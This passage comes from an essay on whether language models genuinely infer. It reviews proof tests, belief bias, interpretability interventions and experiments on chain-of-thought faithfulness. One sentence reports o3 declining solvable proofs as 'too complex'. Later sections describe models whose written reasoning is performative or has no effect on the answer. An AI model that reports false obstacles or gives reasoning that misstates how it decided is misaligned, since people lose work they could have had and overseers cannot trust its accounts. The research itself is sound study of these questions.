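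For an agential theorist, the case resembles someone who says "p, so q, but p doesn't support q", except that the researchers asked about each step separately from the proof. If the reasoner is a single conversation, one reasoner wrote the proof and another rejected it, so neither contradicted itself. An experimenter who wanted to catch one reasoner in a contradiction would have to ask about the step in the same conversation, right after the proof, and see whether the model still relied on the step afterwards.

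Another of their tests allows only one rule of inference, *modus ponens*, and three general axioms. Gemini 3.1 proved 71 percent of 200 short theorems this way, and GPT-5.2 proved 39 percent. People find such proofs awkward too. When the strongest models misapplied the rule, they mostly combined "if p, then q" with some statement other than p. A program with *modus ponens* built in never does that. Anyone who thinks these models have the rule built in must explain what interfered with it, or say that a model can have the rule and still write the step incorrectly.

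### When the conclusion is believable

The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since grass also needs water and isn't a flower. People often accept such arguments, and they often reject valid ones with absurd conclusions. Psychologists call this belief bias, which Evans, Barston and Pollard described in 1983. Researchers who study language models usually call it a content effect.

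Dasgupta and colleagues found that early large language models also tended to call arguments valid when the content was believable and invalid when it wasn't, according to *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026). Abe and colleagues found the same tendency in models from 2023 and 2024. Without worked examples, Llama-3-70B solved 61 percent of deductive problems whose main premise agreed with common sense and 41 percent of those whose main premise contradicted it. GPT-4 solved 74 and 68 percent, respectively.

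Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 later models on 160 syllogisms. For each model, they subtracted its accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief conflict from its accuracy on those where the two agree. The difference was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and under 2 points for the four most accurate models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-20B.

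The large differences are misleading because the researchers classed nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms on which logic and belief "agree" are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 on which they conflict. A program that always answered "incorrect" would score 78 percent on the first group and 26 percent on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points, even though it ignored the content of the syllogisms. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 percent of the valid syllogisms, so most of its apparent bias is probably a general tendency to answer "incorrect".

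The best models' results don't have this problem, since those models got nearly everything right in both groups. Poddar and colleagues also replaced the meaningful terms with invented ones such as "blargs" and "zimons". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on both versions 99.2 percent of the time. A model would behave this way if it had what Shea calls a non-content-specific procedure, one that gives the right answer whatever the argument is about.

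But a lookup table would behave this way too. SemEval, a series of competitions for language software, included a task on content effects in syllogisms in 2026. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that got a perfect score by extracting the form of each syllogism, partly with a language model, and looking it up in a list of the 24 classically valid forms. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates the sentences into logical formulas and uses a theorem prover to check validity. Both teams removed the influence of content by using something other than the language model to decide whether a syllogism was valid. A language model with a perfect score might have learned the list or might work out each case, and researchers who look for circuits inside models are trying to find out which.

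Language models still show content effects. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements often remained biased by plausibility even when the researchers told them to reason step by step and ignore it. The models wrote logical-looking steps towards the verdict that matched how believable the conclusion was.

The newest models differ widely on a related weakness, confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, though extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured a confirmation effect of 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol and no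 detectable effect in Claude Opus 5. Neither study used syllogisms, but the results suggest that such biases depend on the model and so are not an inevitable result of predicting tokens.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* compares what a model does with the reasons it gives. In one experiment, a language model chose compiler settings to make programs run faster and explained why each choice should work. Its choices helped 72 percent of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41 percent of the time. For one program, it proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor must fetch data from slower memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the cache-miss rate barely changed.

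In a second experiment, the model adjusted the settings used to train a neural network, and the pattern reversed. Its explanations matched the measurements 90 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of its choices helped. In one case, it correctly traced unstable training to a change it had made earlier and tried a standard remedy, but the network's loss rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

The paper's conclusion that proper basing is missing doesn't follow from these numbers. Suppose a woman with a cold drinks herbal tea because she believes it kills germs, and she feels better only because the tea is warm. Her explanation is false, but it is still her reason for drinking the tea. A doctor who diagnoses an infection correctly but prescribes a drug that fails has also acted on her diagnosis. The experiments show that the model was often wrong about processors and often chose poor remedies. To show that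 its choices weren't based on its explanations, a researcher would have to change an explanation and find that the choice stayed the same.

People would also fail a test that required their explanations to match the real causes of what they do. The paper cites a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose subjects gave plausible reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with how they chose. It also describes craftsmen and chess grandmasters who act well because of their experience but can't explain how they do it.

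It finds one difference in people's favour. A doctor who can't treat a disease usually knows it and refers the patient to someone else, whereas the model prescribes with the same confidence whether or not it can treat the disease. Not every model does this. In the proof-writing tests, o3 sometimes returned an empty proof with a note that the problem was too complex, though it also did so on problems that Gemini 3.1 solved in under 50 steps.

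People also make mistakes on the logical tests. Besides belief bias, they are prone to conversion errors, such as inferring "All B are A" from "All A are B". If mistakes like these showed that a system doesn't reason, it would follow that most people don't reason. The simple errors in the middle of proofs may be different. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a competent mathematician wouldn't make them, and that a beginner who did would make them consistently. That sounds right for a mathematician with time to reread her work, but they didn't test any people. Someone writing fifty lines about A15 and A16 might well make such an error and recognise it when it was pointed out.

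### Proofs that nobody had written before

These failures have to be weighed against a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

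In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

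A model can't retrieve a stored proof of something that nobody has proved. Its training text may well have contained many of the lemmas, but choosing and combining them is also most of what mathematicians do. Luck can't explain the proof either. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein reports that his checks also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines. Even if each line offered only two options, there would be more than 10²²⁰⁰⁰ possible files. Whatever produced the proof must have been guided, directly or indirectly, by which statements follow from which.

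Some of that guidance came from a human, Levent Alpöge, who steered the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). OpenAI's model had less help. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that it received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

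These successes are compatible with the mistakes in the proof-writing tests. A system that gets one step in a hundred wrong can still produce a flawless proof if something catches the bad steps and it tries again. But this makes it harder to tell where the proof's validity comes from. Lean checks only the text of a proof and would certify the same file if a typist had copied it without understanding it, so certification alone doesn't show how the steps were found.

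One system might produce such a file by applying rules of inference to what it has already established. Another might propose steps by association and discard those that a checker rejects. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could count the first as inferring, but in the second the checker would supply the logic. In the proof-writing tests, models wrote whole proofs before any program checked them, and about 99 percent of GPT-5.2's lines were free of logical errors, so it is unlikely that a checker supplied all the logic for models like GPT-5.2. The tests don't show whether the model wrote each valid line because of the earlier lines it cited or for some other reason that usually gives the same result.

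## Interventions on a model's internal states

The proof-writing tests did not show whether a model writes a valid line because of the earlier lines it cites. Answers alone can't settle this, but anyone with the model's weights can record every vector it computes, change one of them, and let the computation continue.

### From reading a state to changing it

One way to read the vectors is to train a probe, a separate and usually simple program that uses them to predict some fact about the input. If a probe can predict from the vectors whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, they contain that information, but the network may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, you might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but that wouldn't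 show that the pond represents the word.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling part of the network and seeing what it can no longer do. This is a blunt tool, because networks usually spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. Activation patching is more precise:

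1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its vectors. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the German prompt again, but replace one vector with its saved counterpart from the French run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the substituted vector carried information that decides the answer. Researchers can repeat this at every layer and position to map the route the information takes.

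Even a state that carries information and affects the output may not represent anything, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. In their later survey, Millière and Buckner suggest a test. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe reads "plural" from its vectors. If changing only that part of the vectors to "singular" corrects the verb, this is evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The test still relies on a theory of what the state is supposed to track.

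Millière and Buckner recount an early success for these methods by Li and colleagues, who trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. Probes could nevertheless read the position of the pieces from its vectors, and when the researchers altered this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the model works out the board using many local rules that each cover only certain situations. So a network can have and use a largely accurate internal board without having one general procedure for updating it.

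### Following a chain of assignments

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) gives better evidence of a general procedure, in a transformer trained from scratch. Each problem was a 17-line program. Each of the first 16 lines set a letter to a digit or to the value of another letter, and the model had to give the value of the letter on the last line. If the program includes b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the letter on the last line is z, the answer is 8. Other lines formed chains that led elsewhere or branched off from the right one. The model trained on 450,000 of these programs, with chains of one to four steps, and on no other text.

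For the first 800 training steps, the model learned little more than that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12 percent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 percent because it had found a shortcut. The digit for a long chain tended to be near the top of the generated programs, so the model gave the digit on line 1, or sometimes line 2. Later in training, its accuracy rose to over 99.9 percent. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases.

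To find out how the trained model did this, the researchers changed the digit at the start of the chain, say from 8 to 3, and saved the vectors from that run. They then copied these vectors one at a time into a run on the original program and checked whether the answer became 3. The copies that changed the answer showed that the digit's influence moved along the chain, from the "8" in b = 8 to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and finally to the query. One attention head helped with both the second and the third step, which suggests that the model reuses the same operation. In four-step programs, the researchers could trace the digit's influence only partway along the chain.

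They also found that ten directions in the vectors encode digits and 26 others encode variable names. Swapping only the digit part between two programs had the predicted effect in 92 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent for swapping only the name part.

If we read "=" as identity, the model seems to follow a logical rule that takes it from z = q and q = 8 to z = 8. This is good evidence for the built-in rule that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require for a bare inferential transition. When the researchers kept a tenth of the letter and digit combinations out of training, the model did just as well on them. It also solved chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer wasn't near the top of the program. The separate parts for names and digits are also some evidence of a language-like format, since each can change without the other.

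But the line-1 shortcut never went away. When the answer to a longer chain is on line 1, an early layer carries the digit's influence straight to the end of the program instead of along the chain. This violates the condition that nothing else intervenes to produce the conclusion. The model's accuracy on such programs also drops sharply when they are much shorter or longer than those it trained on. By Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, the model seems to infer some of its correct answers but not others.

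### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a syllogistic procedure in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model trained on ordinary text rather than on a single task. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C, which is correct, and B, which only repeats the first premise. They then replaced the second B with a new letter, so that the premises no longer connected, and copied vectors from the model's run on the intact prompt into its run on the broken one.

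The group of attention heads they found, which they call a circuit, works by correcting an error:

1. Some heads pick up that "A are" was followed by B earlier in the prompt, and raise the score of B.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. One head uses this information to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, and C comes out ahead.

Disabling these heads made the model worse at the task. Keeping them and replacing the output of all the other heads with an average restored its full performance. The result was the same with numbers instead of letters, and with "Each … is" instead of "All … are".

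The circuit therefore works largely the same way whatever the subject matter, but it may not implement a rule of inference. Lowering the score of whichever term occurs twice would also produce invalid arguments. Given "All whales are mammals. All whales are sea creatures. Therefore, all mammals are", it would favour "sea creatures", although some mammals, such as dogs, are not sea creatures. The researchers tested 15 forms of syllogism, all of them valid, so their results don't show whether the circuit distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones.

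The model's scores on those forms are also evidence against a general grasp of syllogisms. It preferred the right term 67 percent of the time on the whale form, but only 4 percent of the time on the form "All salmon are fish; no whales are fish; so no whales are salmon". Guessing between the two terms would have given 50 percent. Kim and colleagues say that the mechanism differs from how human experts systematically apply abstract rules.

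World knowledge can also override the circuit. When real words replaced the letters, the model still depended on these heads. But when the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit alone no longer restored the model's performance. Other heads, which seem to encode world knowledge, were affecting the answer. A further test confirmed this by changing the subject of the syllogism, which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. The average gap between their scores hardly changed with letters but shrank by 0.66 with words, although the effect with words varied greatly from one syllogism to another.

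So the condition that nothing else intervenes fails for many syllogisms about real things, because heads outside the circuit interfere. Researchers can identify this interference without relying on the wrong answers alone, which gives defenders of the computational view some of the independent evidence they need. But the circuit itself may be a trick for avoiding repeated words. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in several other models, including one from the Llama family. None of these models had more than about 1.5 billion parameters, and the heads' contributions became more complex as models grew.

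### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then retrieve the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, they built a replacement model that imitates Claude using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another and hypothesised that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

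The researchers then tested the hypothesis on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it continued with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Substituting some places that weren't US states required a stronger intervention, possibly because they fit less naturally into a mechanism set up for states.

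These experiments make it very unlikely that the model only reproduced a memorised sentence, though the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. They chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and say it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

It is less clear that a rule connects the steps. The researchers found activity for Texas, which may not amount to a full claim, such as that Dallas is in Texas. A purely associative mind of the kind that Gottlieb and colleagues describe could go from DALLAS to TEXAS, and then from TEXAS and CAPITAL together to AUSTIN. Switching TEXAS to CALIFORNIA would lead it to SACRAMENTO.

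Researchers could use made-up, one-directional relations to test whether a model represents a relation or only links two names. Suppose a prompt states that Tol employs Mira and Mira employs Kesh, then asks who employs Tol's employee's employee. The answer is Mira, but a link between "Mira" and "Kesh" doesn't record who employs whom. Researchers could check whether the model's intermediate states do record this, and whether reversing the relation in those states reverses the answer.

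### The same logic about different things

If a model has a logical rule, its internal states should have something in common when it processes arguments of the same form, whatever they are about. For *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write arguments with 30 different logical structures, each on 20 topics and in four languages. They gave these arguments to Qwen and Llama models and averaged the last layer's vectors over each step. Each argument became a series of points, which they treated as a path.

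They compared the paths by position, by "velocity" (the change from one point to the next) and by curvature. The curvature at three successive points is 1/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the circle that passes through them. The similarities for one small model, Qwen3 0.6B, were as follows, where 1 is the highest possible score:

| What the arguments share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
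| Logical structure | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The position of a path through the model's internal states depends mostly on the language of the argument, but its curvature depends more on the logic. When the researchers shuffled the order of the steps, the similarity in curvature between arguments with the same logic fell from 0.53 to 0.02. They conclude that models have internalised logical structure and aren't just parroting text.

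This is weaker evidence than the patching experiments provide. Arguments with the same structure also tend to have the same kinds of sentence in the same places, such as a supposition at step two and an "if" at step five. The paths might bend alike for that reason, and shuffling the steps would remove this similarity too. Zhou and colleagues also didn't change any internal state, so the curvature may have no effect on the model's output. Their models only processed arguments that GPT-5 had already written, and they say they can't relate the geometry to the accuracy of a model's answers. To show that a rule operates on these states, someone would have to alter a path and find that the model then reached a different conclusion.

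### Whether the states have the right format

A network could pass all these tests for a rule and still fail the requirement that its internal states be language-like. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers don't use variable binding (attaching values to variables) and have only a limited ability to recombine parts systematically. The model that learned to follow assignments is evidence against the first claim, at least as a claim about what transformers can do.

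Ordinary language models seem to do something similar. If a text says that Anna lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo, a model has to keep track of who lives where. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found that models do this with "binding ID" vectors, which work like one pair of matching labels on Anna and Rome and another pair on Ben and Oslo. They found these vectors in every sufficiently large model from two families, and could transplant them from one task to another.

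Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers have a more basic limitation. He classifies formats by the operations they allow. A set has no order, a list has exactly one, and a graph has more structure than any list. He argues that human language requires something richer than a list, and that transformers support lists at best. He accepts that they must represent facts about grammatical structure, but a model could do this without having structured representations. Similarly, a picture of a graph carries information about the graph, but you can't add a node to the picture and have its connections update. Klein's argument concerns simple models, with examples from the first GPT. He has said that he isn't entirely happy with the draft, though he stands by its general argument.

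Even if Klein is right, a list may be enough for the whale syllogism, since a rule could operate on a list with one place for "whales" and another for "mammals". The richer formats matter more for sentences inside other sentences, such as "If it is false that p only if q, then r". Klein also allows that complex formats can be built out of simple ones, but a model that follows one path through a branching web of assignments may not have built one. It may follow the links one by one without ever representing the web as a unit. Probes of that model failed to find the whole program in any single vector, and at best they got 31 percent of the assigned values right.

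Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several formats, so researchers shouldn't expect one answer for the whole model. This seems sensible, and it means a finding about grammar may not carry over to syllogisms.

Behaviour gives only indirect evidence about the format of a model's internal states. In four experiments reported in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), language models learned logical rules from examples and matched human learning better than symbolic programs with built-in logical concepts did. The paper suggests that some of the models therefore have logical concepts, which is one criterion for a language of thought. Rothschild sees language models as proof that a system can learn to reason in a natural language without already having a language of thought. Both could be right, because a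 model might acquire language-like states by learning a language.

Having sentence-like states would still not be enough for reasoning because, as Gottlieb and colleagues point out, an association can link two such states as wholes, regardless of their structure. Researchers can test for this by changing one part of a state and seeing whether the corresponding part of the conclusion changes. The swaps of digits and variable names did roughly this.

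### When a cause is a premise

Even if the Texas features produce the answer "Austin", an agential philosopher can reply that Wilt's belief about the lettuce also produced his football forecast. Both cases seem to satisfy Kevin McCain's condition for basing, since intervening on the cause would change the result.

Changing the content of the cause has different effects in the two cases. If Wilt had believed instead that the carrots had gone soft, we would have no reason to expect a forecast about a different team. But when a representation of California replaces the one of Texas, the model gives California's capital. This makes the representation of Texas more like a premise than Wilt's belief about the lettuce is, though an association could produce the same pattern.

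A better test would be whether reasons can change the state. There is also a Dallas in Oregon, whose capital is Salem. Suppose a user adds "I mean the Dallas in Oregon", Oregon features replace the Texas features, and the model answers "Salem". If the answer goes back to "Austin" when researchers hold the Texas features in place, the message must have worked by changing the intermediate state. Gottlieb and colleagues could say that the word "Oregon" merely called up new associations. So the researchers should also try "I don't mean the Dallas in Oregon", which mentions the same places but gives no reason to abandon Texas. If the Texas features stayed active after this message and similar ones, the state would be responding to what the user said about Dallas and not just to the word "Oregon".

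This would still leave open whether the premise belongs to the model or only to one of its parts. Researchers could replace the internal state for Texas with the one for California throughout a conversation and ask further questions. If only the model's answer about the capital changed, the state would look like part of a narrow mechanism for naming capitals. If the model also placed Dallas in California, gave directions accordingly and withdrew the claim when a user objected, it would be much more natural to say that the model had accepted the premise throughout the conversation.

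Boghossian would also want the model to take the premise to support the conclusion. The closest thing an experimenter could look for is a state that tracks whether a step is good. The proof-writing tests showed that models can judge steps. Suppose researchers found the state behind those judgements and showed that it was also active while the model wrote proofs. If they could then stop the model from drawing a conclusion by changing this state without changing the premises, the state would play much of the role that Boghossian gives to taking. Melis, who explains taking partly by a thinker's dispositions, should regard that as significant. Boghossian probably would not, because changing a model's internal state has no bearing on whether we hold machines responsible.

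Interventions can more easily show that a model has *not* drawn a conclusion from certain premises than that it has. When the assignment-following model uses its line-1 shortcut, researchers can alter the states along the chain and the answer mostly stays the same. An agential philosopher and a defender of the computational view can agree that the model didn't base that answer on the chain of assignments, even if they disagree about what else inference requires.

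## Experiments on written reasoning: does the conclusion rest on the steps?

A chain of thought is easier to test than a forward pass because its steps are written out. Researchers don't have to find and alter the right vectors to catch a model using a shortcut in place of its premises. A chain of thought also looks more like inference. A model writes "Whales are mammals", takes that sentence as input and then writes "so whales have kidneys". This resembles the step from premise to conclusion that an agential philosopher couldn't find among the weights and vectors. But the resemblance is little evidence of inference if the model would have written the same conclusion without the premise.

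### What writing adds to a forward pass

Suppose one of five cups hides a ball, and a long list gives swaps such as "second and fifth". You find the ball by following it through each swap. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the list is. Each layer does many things at once, which allows some shortcuts, but theorists expect that no fixed number of layers is enough for every list. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to combine the last written position with the next swap.

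Millière and Buckner cite theoretical results by Li and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve serial problems it can't solve in one pass. These results concern what a transformer can do with a chain, and a trained model may use its chain differently. The content of a written step might contribute to the answer, as the ball's position does. The step might instead help only by giving the network more tokens to compute over, in which case a row of dots would work as well. Or the answer might already be fixed when the model writes the step.

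Dots can't replace writing in the cup problem. They let the network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence, because information at one position can reach later positions only at higher layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token. So if a model solves a problem that needs more serial steps than its layers allow, its written tokens must carry intermediate results, though perhaps in a code no reader would recognise.

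### Answers fixed before the writing ends

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a chain after which further writing no longer changes the answer. They ran three open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut each chain after its first sentence, after its second and so on, each time adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to force an answer. At each cut they recorded the model's confidence *p*ᵢ, the probability it gave to the first token of that answer.

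The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁. If the confidence after successive sentences were 0.10, 0.15, 0.91 and 0.92, the boundary would be the sentence that raised it from 0.15 to 0.91. Real chains often contain such a jump. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Google's Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

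The researchers then changed some numbers by up to five in gpt-oss-20b's chains for competition mathematics problems. The model kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95 percent when they changed a fifth of those after it. Changing a number leaves the chain about as long as before, so the early steps must have contributed more than extra room for computation.

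Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. The word is a little too strong, because changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28 percent of runs. The two tests also differed in a way that favours their conclusion. When they damaged the early numbers, they removed all the later text, including any check that might have caught the error, but they left the early working intact when they damaged the later numbers.

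In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its vectors partway through the chain. For comparison, they had another language model read the same part of the chain and identify which answer, if any, the first model had settled on. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted its answer with over 90 percent confidence from the start.

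To measure this mismatch across a whole test, the researchers compared how fast predictions from the text and from the vectors improved as the chain went on. A difference near 0 means that both improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, where most questions call for recall, and 0.012 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. So DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning is much more performative on easy questions than on hard ones.

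Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on how hard the task was. This may be partly because they left out every problem that a model could answer correctly without a chain of thought. Those are probably the problems where the answer most often doesn't depend on the written steps.

Even when a probe can read an answer early, the model may have reached it by inference, combining several facts within a single forward pass, as Claude did in getting from Dallas to Austin. If the answer really is fixed that early, these experiments rule out only that the model drew it from the sentences it wrote afterwards.

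### Checks that work and checks that don't

If you add up a restaurant bill twice and get 84 euros both times, the second sum doesn't change the answer, but it would have mattered if you had made a mistake the first time. Sentences after the commitment boundary might work the same way. Cutting them off can't distinguish a check that would have caught an error from one that is only for show.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered numbers early in a model's chain of reasoning but left a correct check further down. In one example the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored the check and gave a wrong one.

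Their score for a step combines two such experiments. *N* is the change in the probability of the model's original answer when they alter the step and leave the earlier ones intact. *S* is the change when they alter the step after also altering the earlier ones. The score is ½(|*N*| + |*S*|). Suppose altering a step that checks the earlier working lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when that working is intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when it has been altered. The score is then ½(0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.2, and nearly all of it comes from the check's effect when the earlier working has been altered.

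Even by this generous standard, many steps had almost no effect. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30 percent of those written by the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B scored 0.005 or less. Deleting the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps largely preserved its accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. High-scoring and low-scoring steps are mixed throughout a chain, so a reader can't assume that the steps in the first half all matter.

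Changing numbers is a poor way to test a step that states a plan. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead had a model continue its chain 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. Of the continuations that began before the sentence, they counted only those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place, to isolate the sentence's effect.

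One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the first digit's leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430 and worked out from this that the number has 19 binary digits. The thirteenth sentence greatly increased the share of continuations that ended correctly. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would have missed its importance, because the model had only begun the calculation.

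In 20 chains of reasoning for ten problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt about earlier work influenced the answer more than those that carried out calculations. The main model was small, and the researchers call the work preliminary. But the result shows why the most influential sentences aren't necessarily the premises the answer is based on. "Let me convert it to decimal" changes the answer without being a premise for it. "The number is 419,430 in decimal" is a premise, but it may have little influence because a model that already has the plan will usually work out the figure again.

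### Training on the wrong maze

Other experiments give models reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned only from mazes and correct paths. Others also learned to write out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. A\* keeps a list of squares to explore and picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. Each written step records a square and these two distances, so a program can check whether every step is valid.

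For a third group of models, the researchers shuffled the search records among the training problems, so that each maze came with the search record of a different maze. The models trained only on paths solved 10.0 percent of new mazes of the same kind. Those trained on correct records solved 79.9 percent, and those trained on shuffled records solved 83.3 percent without ever writing a valid record. After further training that rewarded correct paths, the models trained on correct records solved 89.6 percent and those trained on shuffled records solved 99.5 percent.

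Valid records weren't closely tied to correct answers, even in models trained on them. On problems harder than any in its training, one such model found the correct path 16.2 percent of the time, and only about half of those paths came with a valid record. In another model, rewarding correct paths raised accuracy from 56 to 89 percent, while the share of correct answers with valid records fell from 81 to 43 percent.

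The shuffled records described a different maze, so they can't have helped by giving reasons for the path. They may have helped by allowing extra computation. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could effectively replace a readable chain. But the maze results alone don't show that the models needed the extra tokens when solving a new maze. Training on the records may instead have taught them something general about grids and paths. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a 2025 position paper, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may be what matters. Whichever explanation is right, a transformer can give correct answers after a chain that contains no reasons for them.

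The maze results don't show that chains in large language models are equally irrelevant, because the mazes were small enough to solve without writing down valid intermediate results and the models had never seen ordinary language. In gpt-oss-20b, changing a few numbers changed many answers. Outside researchers can't run most of these tests on the leading commercial models because, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not reveal the raw chains of their reasoning models.

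### Remembering by writing

Written reasoning helps even with questions that seem to need no reasoning, such as what year someone entered a hall of fame. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, June 2026) describes research at Google on such questions. Models that could write a chain of reasoning before answering gave correct answers that they almost never reached without one, even over many attempts.

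In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning chain mattered by replacing it with "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. On one set of questions, accuracy was 20.6 percent without a chain and 26.2 percent with this filler. On another set, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain came partly from the extra computation, not just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On the first set, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and hurt beyond that, and it never helped as much as a real chain.

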